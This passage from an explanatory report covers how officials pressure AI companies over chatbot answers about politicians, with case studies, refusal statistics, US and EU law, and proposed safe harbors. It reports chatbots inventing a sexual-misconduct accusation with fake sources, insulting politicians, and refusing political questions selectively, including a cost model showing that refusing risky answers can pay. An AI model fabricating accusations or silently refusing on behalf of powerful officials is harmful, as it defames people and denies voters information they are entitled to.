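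Checking the direction of factual errors is simpler, because no one has to decide which politician is better. An unbiased chatbot's errors should go in both directions, so it should wrongly add missed votes to a senator's record about as often as it removes real ones. If its errors keep making Vale's party look worse than the official records do and Marsh's party look better, that pattern is evidence of slant.

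## How officials have put pressure on AI companies, and with what effect

Tests like these can show whether a politician has good reason to complain about a chatbot. But an official can pressure a company without testing anything, and the pressure can work even if the complaint would fail in court. A congressman from Ohio showed this in 2010, before voters used chatbots to ask about politicians.

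### Driehaus and the billboard

Steve Driehaus, a Democrat who opposed abortion, voted for the Affordable Care Act in 2010. The Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard against his re-election that read, "Shame on Steve Driehaus! Driehaus voted FOR taxpayer-funded abortion." Driehaus said the claim was false. At the time, Ohio law punished anyone who knowingly or recklessly published a false statement about a candidate to influence an election, with up to six months in prison or a $5,000 fine for a first offense.

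On October 4, a month before the election, Driehaus complained to the state's elections commission. A panel found enough substance in the complaint to send it to a full hearing. The company that owned the billboard space refused to display the message after Driehaus's lawyer threatened legal action, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Constitutionality of Proscriptions on False Statements About Candidates* (2023). Driehaus lost the election and withdrew his complaint, so the commission never decided whether the message was false.

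The List had meanwhile challenged the law in federal court. Lower courts dismissed the case because Driehaus's complaint was no longer pending and any future one was speculative. In June 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously let the challenge proceed because the group planned to make similar statements and had already faced one complaint, according to SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*. The Court did not rule on the law itself. A district judge struck the law down that September, and the Sixth Circuit agreed in February 2016, more than five years after the billboard dispute.

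The law's standard resembled actual malice, but it did little to protect critics because the process hurt them before anyone applied that standard. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, Cole (2016) wrote for the Sixth Circuit that anyone could file a complaint and that the commission had no way to screen out frivolous ones before a hearing. He cited Ohio's attorney general, who had told the Supreme Court that some complainants timed their filings to cause the most disruption just before a vote. A preliminary finding could damage a campaign at once, while the final ruling might come after the election. The law also covered businesses that merely carried the message, such as the billboard company.

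Driehaus's separate defamation claim failed too. An appeals court found that the List had not acted with actual malice and that its statements were not wholly untrue. The List and a second group that had challenged the law received $1.3 million for their lawyers' fees.

An AI provider writes its chatbot's answers, so it is more responsible for them than the billboard company was for the List's message. But neither company gains much from defending one sentence about one politician, so both have reason to give in.

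### Complaints about AI answers since 2024

Officials have used several kinds of power against AI answers about politicians. Missouri's 2025 letters over the ranking of Donald Trump are one example.

| Date | What the AI system wrote | What officials did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2024 | Google's Gemini reported that some experts called Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist | A minister accused Google of breaking the law, and his ministry issued an advisory requiring approval for unreliable AI models | Google said it had worked to address the issue; the ministry dropped the approval rule |
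| July 2025 | Grok insulted Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | Prosecutors opened an investigation, and a court blocked some posts | Grok remained available in Turkey |
| July 2025 | Grok insulted Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk and other politicians | A minister asked the European Commission to investigate and raised the possibility of switching off X | No known penalty for the insults |
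| October–November 2025 | Google's Gemma invented a sexual misconduct accusation against Senator Marsha Blackburn | Blackburn demanded answers and told Google to shut the model down | Google removed Gemma from one of its websites |
| September–October 2026 | The US government's own chatbot contradicted Trump about the 2020 election | Unknown | The chatbot stopped answering some political questions |

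The Indian dispute began when the journalist Arnab Ray posted Gemini's answer to the question "Is Modi a fascist?" According to the South China Morning Post's *Google AI’s answer on whether Modi is ‘fascist’ sparks outrage in India*, Gemini replied that Modi had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". Gemini attributed this value judgment to others, but Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for information technology, said the answer directly violated India's rules for online platforms and several provisions of its criminal code.

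The government had a fairer complaint about consistency. The Tribune's *AI tool's reply on PM has Google in trouble* reported that when a user asked Gemini a similar question about Trump, it suggested a Google search instead of answering. A voter could reasonably object to that difference without thinking the answer about Modi was wrong.

On March 1 the ministry said in an advisory that companies needed explicit government approval to offer AI models that were still in testing or unreliable. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) links the advisory to the Modi answer and to the general election a few weeks away. The advisory did not specify the consequences of ignoring it, according to the Institute of South Asian Studies' *India's Nimble AI Approach*, and the ministry revoked it on March 15. Benzinga's *Google Apologizes For AI Misstep, Admits Gemini's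 Unreliability On PM Modi Query* (2024) reported that, according to the minister, Google had apologized to the government. In its public statement, Google said only that Gemini might be unreliable on political topics and that the company had worked quickly to address the problem.

Turkey went further on July 9, 2025, when an Ankara court blocked some of Grok's posts under laws that set prison terms of up to four years for insulting the president, the republic's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, or religious values. According to the law professor Yaman Akdeniz, cited in Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025), authorities had identified about 50 posts. A minister said Turkey would block Grok entirely if necessary. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights had found that Turkey violated freedom of expression by convicting a man of insulting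 Erdoğan, and had called for a change to its law on insulting the president. That ruling follows from *Lingens*, since the Turkish law protects the president from criticism more strongly than it protects other people.

On the same day, Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, asked the European Commission to investigate Grok under the Digital Services Act, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. Grok had called Tusk a traitor, among cruder insults. Notes from Poland reported that it had also insulted Mateusz Morawiecki, a former prime minister from the rival party, so Gawkowski was not simply defending his own side. His letter also concerned antisemitic posts, which raise different legal issues from insults to a prime minister. Brussels Signal's *Polish minister ponders X ban after expletive-ridden posts by Musk’s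 Grok chatbot* (2025) reported that he was willing to consider switching off X, which would have cut off millions of users because of one chatbot.

Grok's account announced the removal of "inappropriate" posts the day before the two governments acted, after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League about antisemitism, according to Reuters' *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments* (2025). The dates therefore do not support crediting the governments with the cleanup. Polskie Radio reported that Grok also switched to replying only with images. When Global Voices asked Grok about the Turkish order for *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025), it replied that it was carrying on "with a bit more caution". This reply is not evidence of a change, because a chatbot can make up a description of its own settings.

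The European Commission opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026, mainly because people had used it to make sexualized images of real people. The Commission does not appear to have acted on the Polish insults.

### A justified complaint and an excessive demand

Senator Blackburn's complaint was the strongest in the table. At a Senate hearing on October 29, 2025, she told a Google executive that Gemma had falsely linked her and Robby Starbuck, who was already suing Google, to accusations of child rape. The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive about another answer. When asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma had made up a state trooper, a relationship involving "non-consensual acts" and links to news articles that did not exist. It also gave the wrong year for her state senate campaign.

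She asked in her letter how Gemma had produced the accusation, what tests Google had run and how it would prevent similar answers. These are reasonable questions about a false accusation of a serious crime, and she included the prompt and the reply so that Google could check what had happened. But she also asked what Google had done about political bias, and told the company to shut Gemma down until it could control the model.

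Google responded by removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. It said it had built Gemma for developers and researchers and never meant people to use it for factual questions (Nusca, 2025, *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*). Developers could still download and run the model. Blackburn objected that this left the false accusation in circulation (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*). She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's consumer chatbot, did not invent the accusation when asked the same question, so Google evidently knew how to prevent it.

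Her claim of bias against conservatives is much weaker. Castro, in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*, reports that only the smallest model in the latest Gemma series made the false claim, and that it gave nearly identical answers about several Democratic senators. Small models retain fewer facts, so this one was probably completing a familiar kind of sentence for whichever name it received. This suggests that Google needed to fix a defect rather than a political slant, though it doesn't excuse the accusation. By November 21 Blackburn was telling Google to shut down its AI models "completely", which would have removed true answers about every politician along with the false ones about a few.

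Republicans were objecting to government pressure on AI companies while applying it themselves. She first raised the matter at a hearing about officials who pressure technology companies into silencing Americans. Platformer reported that in the same year Representative Jim Jordan demanded records from 16 companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI products.

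None of the officeholders in the table sued an AI company, though politicians do sue over statements in other media. Claims Journal reports that Governor Gavin Newsom of California is suing Fox News for $787 million in the Delaware court that is hearing Starbuck's case. Unlike a politician who sues, a senator who writes a letter does not have to prove actual malice, pay for a trial or wait two years for a result.

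Candidates with no official power have found an easier way to influence chatbots, which is to publish information about themselves. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) reports that Dustin Lloyd, who was running for Missouri's legislature, found that ChatGPT and Gemini had little information about him beyond the basics. He published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website, and the chatbots later connected his life story to his policies. This method risks making chatbots' answers flattering, but his opponents can use it too, and it doesn't require anyone to stay silent.

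The last case in the table involves a government chatbot rather than a private company. The government launched it on America.gov on September 29, 2026, and it soon contradicted Trump's false claim that he had won the 2020 election. By October 1 it had stopped commenting on past elections, though it still debunked some of his other claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). People suspected the administration of interfering, but the article does not establish who made the change. A government may generally choose what its own website publishes, but the danger is that voters will mistake its chatbot for a neutral source.

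### Why refusing can pay

A provider can lose money by answering even if it would win every lawsuit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it earns one cent from each answer about a politician, and that one answer in ten million leads to a dispute costing $500,000 in lawyers, staff time and lost business. The expected cost of an answer is the probability of a dispute multiplied by its cost:

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \times \$500{,}000 = \$0.05$$

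The provider loses four cents on an average answer, so it would do better financially by refusing to answer. It would break even only if disputes were one-fifth as common. Nobody outside the companies knows the true figures, but half a million dollars is less than the lawyers' fees in the Ohio case.

Refusing everything is rarely the most profitable choice, however, because some answers are much riskier than others. Suppose the riskiest 1% of answers account for 90% of the expected cost of disputes. For every ten million questions:

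| Policy | Income from answers | Expected cost of disputes | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | $100,000 | $500,000 | −$400,000 |
| Refuse the riskiest 1% | $99,000 | $50,000 | +$49,000 |
| Refuse every question | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The second policy is the most worrying for voters. The riskiest answers would mostly be unflattering ones about politicians who have the power to cause trouble for providers and often use it. If Senator Vale threatens providers and her challenger does not, a voter may get a full account of the challenger's failings but a refusal when asking about Vale's. A provider could adopt this policy without any political preference, and a test that counted refusals across all politicians would barely detect it.

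The calculation leaves out the benefit to voters, which the provider does not collect. An accurate answer about Vale's record might be worth far more than a cent to someone deciding how to vote. The calculation also leaves out customers who switch to another chatbot when theirs won't answer. If each refusal eventually cost the provider six cents in lost customers, answering would again be the better choice, because it loses only four. Whether companies refuse to answer therefore depends on their competitors as well as on officials.

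### Whether companies have gone silent

Google announced limits on Gemini's election answers in December 2023, two months before anyone posted the answer about Modi, and explained them as caution on an important subject. On March 12, 2024, less than three weeks after Chandrasekhar's accusation, it confirmed that Gemini would not answer many election questions in India and the United States, and would send users to Google Search. The dispute in India therefore did not cause the limits, though it may have made them stricter or longer-lasting.

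Google's limits on Gemini were so broad that, a year later, TechCrunch found it still declined to answer some basic questions, such as who the sitting US president was. Google had loosened the limits considerably by 2026, when Bernard found Gemini answering American election questions and ITS Rio found it ranking Brazilian candidates. Officials had put more pressure on AI companies in the meantime, so fear of officials cannot be the main explanation for how much Gemini answers.

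Other changes suggest that the law and politicians have not frightened the AI industry into a general silence about candidates. Meta AI began ranking Brazilian candidates after Brazil had banned it from doing so. Just before the US midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still recommending candidates.

SpeechMap, a public project that a pseudonymous developer launched in April 2025, measures refusals more systematically. It asks many models to write about contested subjects, including criticism of governments, and uses an AI model to judge whether each one complied, evaded the request or refused. According to TechCrunch, the average model complied with 71.3% of the requests and Grok 3 with 96.2%. OpenAI's models had complied with political requests less often over time, although GPT-4.1 complied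 slightly more often than the models just before it. These figures are out of date because all the companies have replaced those models. They also combine political criticism with other sensitive subjects, so they do not show how often models refuse to criticize politicians.

American companies face the same American laws, so those laws alone can't explain the gap between Grok's refusal rate and the average. The gap must come partly from the companies' own choices about their products.

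The same developer also found refusals that companies may not have intended. He gave models 50 requests, in both English and Chinese, for writing critical of the Chinese government. TechCrunch reported that even Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less likely to comply when he asked in Chinese. He suspected that this came from the training data, because much of the Chinese text on the internet is censored. If he is right, a government's censorship can make a model less willing to criticize it, even when that government has no power over the model's provider.

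Legal fear is a much more convincing explanation for models' refusals where the law requires censorship. China requires public chatbots to uphold the state's "core socialist values". Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked Chinese and foreign models 145 political questions, and the Chinese models refused far more often. Training data may also explain some of the difference, but a Chinese provider that wants to stay in business has little choice but to comply.

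In democracies, the best evidence that AI systems go silent after a legal threat comes from cases about individual people. ChatGPT stopped writing the name Brian Hood after he threatened to sue, and Google removed Gemma from AI Studio within days of Blackburn's letter. The timing makes a connection likely in both cases, and both complaints were about serious false accusations by the AI systems rather than unwelcome opinions. In other cases, companies have other reasons to refuse. Their systems make mistakes about elections, many customers dislike a chatbot that takes sides, and a screenshot of a bad answer can embarrass a company even if no politician complains.

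A better test would compare a chatbot's answers about matched pairs of politicians, only one of whom can punish the provider. If the chatbot discussed a retired senator's missed votes but refused to discuss Vale's, and started refusing only after she complained, the provider's fear of punishment would be the most likely reason. No published study appears to have done this. SpeechMap and the election audits measure how often chatbots refuse, but they were not designed to find out why.

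### What US officials may not do

A US official may criticize a chatbot's answer and ask the company to change it, but the First Amendment does not allow the official to threaten punishment to suppress protected speech. The Supreme Court explained the difference in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she also told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described illegal coercion. It considered her powers, her wording and whether a reasonable recipient would have understood her to be making a threat.

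Suppose Vale writes to a provider about its chatbot:

| Vale's message | Probably coercion? |
|---|---|
| "Prosecutors never investigated me. Here is the article about my colleague. Please correct this." | No |
| "Your ranking of me is a disgrace, and voters should ignore it." | No |
| "Drop the ranking, or I will have your federal contract canceled." | Yes, if she can plausibly carry out the threat |

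The third row depends on Blackburn's power because courts give individual legislators considerable freedom to press companies. In 2021 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon to object that its algorithms promoted a book containing what she considered Covid misinformation. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), the Ninth Circuit found that her letter was persuasion rather than coercion, partly because a single senator could not punish Amazon on her own. By that standard, Blackburn's letters were probably lawful despite their tone. Attorneys general have less freedom because they can open investigations on their own.

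The rule against coercion is clearer than the remedy for it. In July 2025 an appeals court ended the NRA's claim for damages against Vullo because she had qualified immunity, which protects officials unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes it hard for members of the public to sue. Two states and several social media users sued, saying the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid and other subjects. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that they had no standing, or right to bring the case, because they had not shown that officials caused the removals. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts and had begun doing so before the pressure.

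A voter whose chatbot will not discuss Vale would have the same problem, because refusals are hard to explain. The provider could more easily prove what Vale had said to it, but might prefer not to fight. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Platformer that officials who send letters like Missouri's often aren't trying to win in court, because the documents they obtain can embarrass a company in public. She thought the formal rule mattered little if companies had political reasons to appease the officials who broke it.

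### Retaliation

Retaliation law applies when officials punish someone for what they have already said. The FTC has faced two such claims from organizations that rate or criticize others. Media Matters, a liberal group, reported in 2023 that X was showing companies' ads beside pro-Nazi posts. In May 2025 the FTC demanded documents from the group as part of an inquiry into whether advertisers had colluded to boycott some media. In August a federal judge in Washington, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked the demand, finding that Media Matters was likely to prove that the agency was retaliating against it. The FTC appealed.

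NewsGuard, a company that scores news websites for reliability, sued the FTC in February 2026. It alleges that, because officials disliked its scores of conservative outlets, the agency demanded its records and then approved a merger of two advertising groups on terms that stopped them from using ratings like NewsGuard's. The second allegation matters for AI assessments because it describes pressure on a rater's customers. If officials discouraged businesses from buying a chatbot that gave politicians low rankings, they could hurt its provider without demanding anything from the provider itself.

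The clearest ruling involving an AI company concerned military contracts. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked these measures. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had punished it for publicly criticizing the department's position. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge, giving more weight to the government's military needs than to the company's financial losses.

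Lin's ruling concerned Anthropic's own statements, so it did not depend on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. A provider that lost a contract because of its chatbot's assessment of Vale would first have to show that the output is speech. It would also need evidence that the assessment motivated the decision, and the government has many legitimate reasons to choose another supplier.

The federal government has also gained influence over when companies can release new models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw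 its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. No public evidence connects either step to what the models wrote about politicians. Still, a delay of a few weeks could cost a provider far more than the $500,000 dispute in the example above.

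## Rules that could protect independent assessments

Officials can harm a provider over a true answer without winning a case, while someone falsely accused by a chatbot can spend years in court and get nothing. To address both problems, some lawyers have proposed safe harbors, which are rules that protect speakers who meet stated conditions. These rules would protect a provider that assessed politicians honestly from most suits, as long as people could get invented facts corrected.

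The most developed proposals concern false statements of fact. Eugene Volokh would make a provider liable if it ignored a complaint about a specific falsehood. *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (Purnell, 2025) would keep platform immunity for most AI answers but remove it for made-up claims that a provider fails to correct. *Inevitable Errors* (Lidsky and Daves, 2025) would treat a provider as a distributor, like a bookstore, if it warned users about hallucinations and kept records. None of these proposals would make a provider liable for an opinion about a politician.

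### Notice and correction

Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models* that a provider may meet the actual malice standard if it learns of a particular falsehood in its chatbot's answers and refuses to act. He describes a remedy in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a blog post drawn from the article. Suppose Senator Vale's lawyers show that the chatbot has confused her with her colleague. An employee checks the evidence and adds the bribery claim to a table of statements the chatbot may not make. Software then compares each new answer with the table and removes any match before a voter sees it, so the company does not have to retrain the model.

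Judges could adopt this approach without new legislation, because Volokh derives it from existing defamation law. He would require only reasonable steps, since any filter makes mistakes. A filter that looked for "Vale" near "bribery" would block the true statement that she voted for a bribery bill and miss "Vale faced a corruption probe". But he thinks a company that calls filtering impractical should have to prove it.

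Volokh would not require the provider to investigate when someone disputes a credible source, but he sees little excuse for leaving in place an accusation that no source contains. He cites *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989) to support a duty to look into complaints. The Supreme Court found actual malice in that case partly because nobody at a newspaper had listened to tapes that might have cleared the plaintiff.

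The law on this point is less settled than the proposal suggests. Volokh (2021), in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels*, found that courts had not agreed on whether people who innocently post a falsehood online become liable if they leave it up after learning of the error. A provider has a weaker excuse than someone who leaves up an old post, because its chatbot keeps writing the falsehood for new readers.

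A block should also expire or come up for review. If prosecutors did open an investigation of Vale next year, a permanent block would hide true news about her.

Purnell's version is narrower. He would lift immunity only if the system invented a specific accusation that the user did not invite, and the victim suffered actual harm. The victim must also have sent the provider the exact prompt and output with an explanation, and the provider must then have failed to act within a reasonable time. Excluding invited accusations would stop Vale's aides from coaxing a chatbot into making one in order to sue over it. But a provider might trace the bribery claim to articles about her colleague and argue that the system had invented nothing, so a court should ask whether any source accused Vale herself. Vale might also fail to prove actual harm, as politicians often do.

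Lidsky and Daves propose that providers keep search records for a limited time, which would help a victim show who had seen a false statement. But this would reduce voters' privacy, because the records would also show which voters had asked about which politicians, and an official might demand them.

Only a few American states have adopted versions of the Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act, a 1993 model law that limits a plaintiff to provable economic losses if the publisher makes an adequate correction within 45 days of a request. A legislature could extend the idea to chatbots, but 45 days is too long when a voter asks about Vale in October. A deadline of two or three days in the last month of a campaign would be more useful, at least for claims that an employee can check against public records.

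In The Regulatory Review's *What Starbuck v. Google Reveals About AI Liability*, business professor James Andrews proposes duties modeled on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which made American credit agencies disclose their sources and reinvestigate or delete disputed items. The Act worked well for credit reports, and agencies stopped relying on gossip from neighbors and employers about a borrower's character. Similar duties would work badly for assessments of politicians, because much true reporting about them rests on confidential sources that an AI provider cannot verify. An incumbent could get such reporting deleted simply by disputing it.

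In *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh considers perhaps the best argument for complete immunity, that an AI answer gives users a valuable first attempt at their research. A notice rule would preserve nearly all of that value, because it would remove only statements that someone has shown to be false.

### Judgments that show their sources

American courts already give extra protection to an opinion that comes with the true facts behind it. A legislature could turn this into a clearer rule. If an AI system stated the facts behind its verdict on a politician, gave a dated source for each and explained how it weighed them, nobody could sue over the verdict, though the politician could still challenge the facts.

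England has a similar law. Section 3 of the Defamation Act 2013 protects an opinion if the statement indicates its basis and an honest person could have held the opinion on the facts that existed at the time. But the defense fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. That condition suits columnists, but nobody at an AI company has an opinion about most of the politicians its chatbot describes, so Vale could argue that the defense never applies. A version for AI could drop the condition and require only that an honest person could have reached the same verdict.

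A provider could abuse this protection by attaching respectable reasons to a verdict the model reached in another way. For example, a chatbot may write that it gave attendance 60% of the weight when no such calculation took place. Readers can still judge whether the stated facts support the verdict, but the description of the method is false. The protection should therefore cover a claimed formula only if software applied it.

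An assessment with accurate sources can also mislead by leaving out facts, such as Vale's stay in hospital. If her office sent proof of the stay, the provider should have to add the stay to the assessment to keep the protection, but should not have to change its verdict.

### Early dismissal in the United States

Anti-SLAPP laws let courts quickly dismiss suits brought to silence speech on public matters, known as "strategic lawsuits against public participation". The *Anti-SLAPP Legal Guide* from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP) counted 40 states with such laws in March 2026, along with the District of Columbia. In July, Missouri became the seventeenth state to adopt a version of the uniform act, a model law for states, according to RCFP's *Latest Developments*.

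Anti-SLAPP laws require a plaintiff to show early that the case deserves a court's attention, as the Institute for Free Speech's *Anti-SLAPP Statutes* (2025) explains. The stronger laws also pause discovery, make a losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees and allow an immediate appeal if the judge refuses to dismiss. Under a law like that, if Vale sued a provider over "least effective senator", the provider could get the case dismissed before its legal fees grew large, and she would have to pay them.

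AI companies had made little use of anti-SLAPP laws by the end of 2025. Vu (2025), in *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*, noted that neither OpenAI, sued by Walters, nor Google, sued by Wolf River, filed an anti-SLAPP motion. Both companies tried to move their cases to federal court instead. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether state anti-SLAPP laws apply there, and the one that covers Georgia does not apply them. Vu also raised the possibility that AI output does not count as protected speech under these laws.

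RCFP's *Delaware* reports that the state's anti-SLAPP law covers suits filed on or after September 15, 2025. Starbuck sued Google there the following month, but the court let his case continue after an ordinary motion to dismiss, which he could defeat by stating a claim that might succeed. An anti-SLAPP motion would have required him to produce evidence much sooner.

The uniform act generally does not protect businesses from suits over communications related to their sale of goods or services. This exception most naturally covers advertisements, but a plaintiff could argue that it also covers a paid chatbot's answers because they are the service being sold. A legislature that wanted to protect AI assessments would need to settle whether the exception applies to those answers.

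Early dismissal can also be unfair to victims. Evidence that a provider ignored a complaint is usually in the provider's own files, and the victim can't get it while discovery is paused. A dentist whom a chatbot falsely accused of fraud could lose the case for lack of those documents and then owe a large company its legal fees. The uniform act lets a judge allow limited discovery, and in AI cases judges should normally order the provider to hand over the disputed answer and its records of the complaint.

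These laws can also go too far. The Wyoming Legislature (2026) noted that Washington and Minnesota had to replace their first versions after their supreme courts struck them down. Both courts objected that the laws had judges decide disputed facts that belonged to a jury. An anti-SLAPP motion also requires a lawsuit, so it would not have helped Microsoft with the letter from Missouri's attorney general.

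### The European directive

The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP law, Directive (EU) 2024/1069, in April 2024. National courts must be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, make the claimant provide security for costs and penalize abusive suits. The directive protects companies and other organizations as well as individuals, but it covers only civil and commercial cases with cross-border implications, according to eucrim's *Spotlight Anti-SLAPP Directive Published*.

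A case counts as cross-border unless both sides, and everything else relevant, are in the same country as the court. The directive would therefore apply if Vale sued an American provider in her own country, but probably not if she sued a local nonprofit over its AI voting tool, even though the nonprofit is much easier to intimidate. A country can fix this by covering domestic cases too.

Member states had until May 7, 2026 to write the Anti-SLAPP Directive into national law. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) lists final laws in only seven of the 26 countries the directive binds. Hungary had not started, and German lawmakers were still arguing about whether to include domestic cases. The Dutch draft changed a single provision, on security for costs. In July, the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 countries,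 including Germany, Ireland, Italy and Spain, for failing to report complete measures (EAPIL, *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition*, 2026).

Ireland's plans matter because several AI companies have their European headquarters there. Its proposed law would extend the safeguards to privacy and data protection claims, which Vale might otherwise use to avoid the limits of defamation law. Austria's draft covers domestic suits, but the media freedom groups whose letter appears in Komarova (2026), in *Austria*, want the country to protect defendants in criminal cases too. There is a precedent for such cases in Austria, where Chancellor Kreisky brought a private criminal prosecution against the journalist Lingens.

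The directive protects people and organizations that exercise their freedom of expression. If other courts follow the Munich ruling that AI Overviews have no free-speech protection, providers may be unable to use the directive's protection. A national law could avoid this problem by expressly covering AI systems' answers on matters of public interest.

### A press exemption for independent AI answers

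Congress could add AI assessments to the press exemption, so that a provider would not have to report an answer such as "Vote for her opponent" as campaign spending. The Federal Election Commission could give one company similar protection through an advisory opinion, if it had enough members and they agreed. Volokh's view that AI output deserves the same First Amendment protection as articles in The New York Times would support such a rule, though his argument concerns defamation.

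The exemption should depend on who controls the answers. Otherwise, a campaign consultant could build a chatbot, give it a neutral name and run unlimited advocacy through it without telling voters who paid. Existing law denies the exemption to news outlets that a party, political committee or candidate controls. For chatbots, Congress would also have to exclude answers that a campaign had paid for or asked the provider to change. A request to correct a fact should not disqualify an answer, since *Clifton* allows a publisher to check facts with a candidate.

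A broad exemption would also cover a company that openly favored one party, as it covers partisan newspapers. The alternative is to let election officials decide which answers are neutral enough to deserve protection, which would be worse.

### Limits on officials

The designs above offer little protection when a senator telephones a provider's chief executive. Legislatures could require officials to publish their requests to change AI answers, with the date, the answer and any legal power they cited. FIRE's model bill, the SMART Act, would impose a similar requirement on federal officials' contacts with social media companies. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how many orders they receive from national authorities, but this does not cover informal requests.

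Officials could evade a log by using telephone calls or party staff, so providers should have to record the requests too. If Vale asked a provider to remove the false bribery claim, a log entry quoting the claim would spread it further. It would be enough to write "Senator asked for correction of a factual claim and supplied a news article." A candidate who holds no office should not have to appear in the log, because she has no official power to abuse.

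A right to sue over coercion would let people act on what the log records. Federal law already lets people seek damages from state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights, although qualified immunity often defeats these suits. It provides no equivalent right against federal officials who violate free speech. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee where Blackburn raised Gemma's answers, has promised a bill to let people sue federal officials over pressure to censor. To help voters, such a law would have to let both users and providers sue, because a provider that has already given in to pressure has little reason to go to court.

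Companies might treat every complaint as an attack, so the right to sue should cover only threats and promises tied to official power.

### Codes for voting advice applications

Makers of voting advice applications have faced similar problems for much longer. These tools have spread to more than 80 countries since the 1980s, and some now include AI conversational agents, according to the journal editorial *Voting Advice Applications*. In May 2013, about 30 political scientists met in Lausanne, Switzerland, and wrote a declaration that such tools should be open, transparent, impartial and methodologically sound. Kamoen, Serdült and colleagues describe the declaration as the only attempt so far to set quality standards for the tools.

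The declaration has no enforcement body, and good intentions have not been enough to make tools meet ethical standards. Stockinger and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe*, assessed several prominent tools against the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI and found that they scored low on most requirements. The tools' makers did not explain clearly enough that recommendations are subjective, which values and assumptions lay behind them, or how the algorithm worked in terms a user could follow. They also consulted too narrow a range of people.

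A general chatbot would probably do worse, since it may have no fixed questionnaire or algorithm to explain. But the findings also show that publishing a formula is only part of transparency, because the choice of questions affects the matches too. A tool that asks ten questions about immigration and one about housing will produce different matches from one that does the reverse.

### The Wahl-O-Mat ruling

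Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, a public body under the interior ministry, has run the Wahl-O-Mat, a tool that helps voters compare parties, since 2002. About 40 parties ran in the 2019 European Parliament election, but users could compare their answers with those of at most eight parties at a time. Volt, a small party that campaigns across Europe, challenged this limit in court.

On May 20, six days before the vote, the administrative court in Cologne ordered the agency to stop offering the tool in that form. DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019) reports that the court found a violation of the constitutional right to equal opportunity, because the display put smaller and less familiar parties at a disadvantage. Volt had wanted the agency to improve the tool rather than scrap it. Volt and the agency settled three days after the order, and the Wahl-O-Mat went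 back online. Later versions let users compare all the parties at once.

The eight-party limit applied to every party, and the court did not find that the agency had biased the matching formula. The limit still helped established parties, because voters tend to pick names they know. Similarly, applying the same criteria to every candidate it assesses does not make an AI system fair if it assesses only the front-runners. Chatbots that omit small-party candidates have a worse version of the Wahl-O-Mat's flaw, because users may never learn that those candidates exist. Germany had no minimum vote share for that election, so visibility could determine whether a small party won a seat, and Volt won one.

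The ruling rests on a duty that binds public bodies, and German courts have also applied it to public broadcasting. In 2024 the broadcaster WDR left the new party BSW out of a televised election program because the program was limited to parties with a certain number of sitting members of the European Parliament. BSW challenged the decision, as the European Audiovisual Observatory describes, and a higher court ordered WDR to let the party's leading candidate take part. A private AI company does not have the same constitutional duty, but if a government runs an election chatbot or pays a company to run one, challengers could reasonably demand equal treatment.

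Volt got a remedy within days, while Walters waited almost two years for a judgment. But Volt's remedy also took the tool away from every voter for part of the last week of the campaign. Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorf* reported that the university team that helped develop the tool regretted the shutdown. An order to change the display by a fixed date would have served Volt and the public better, if the agency could have made the change in time.

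### Conditions for a safe harbor

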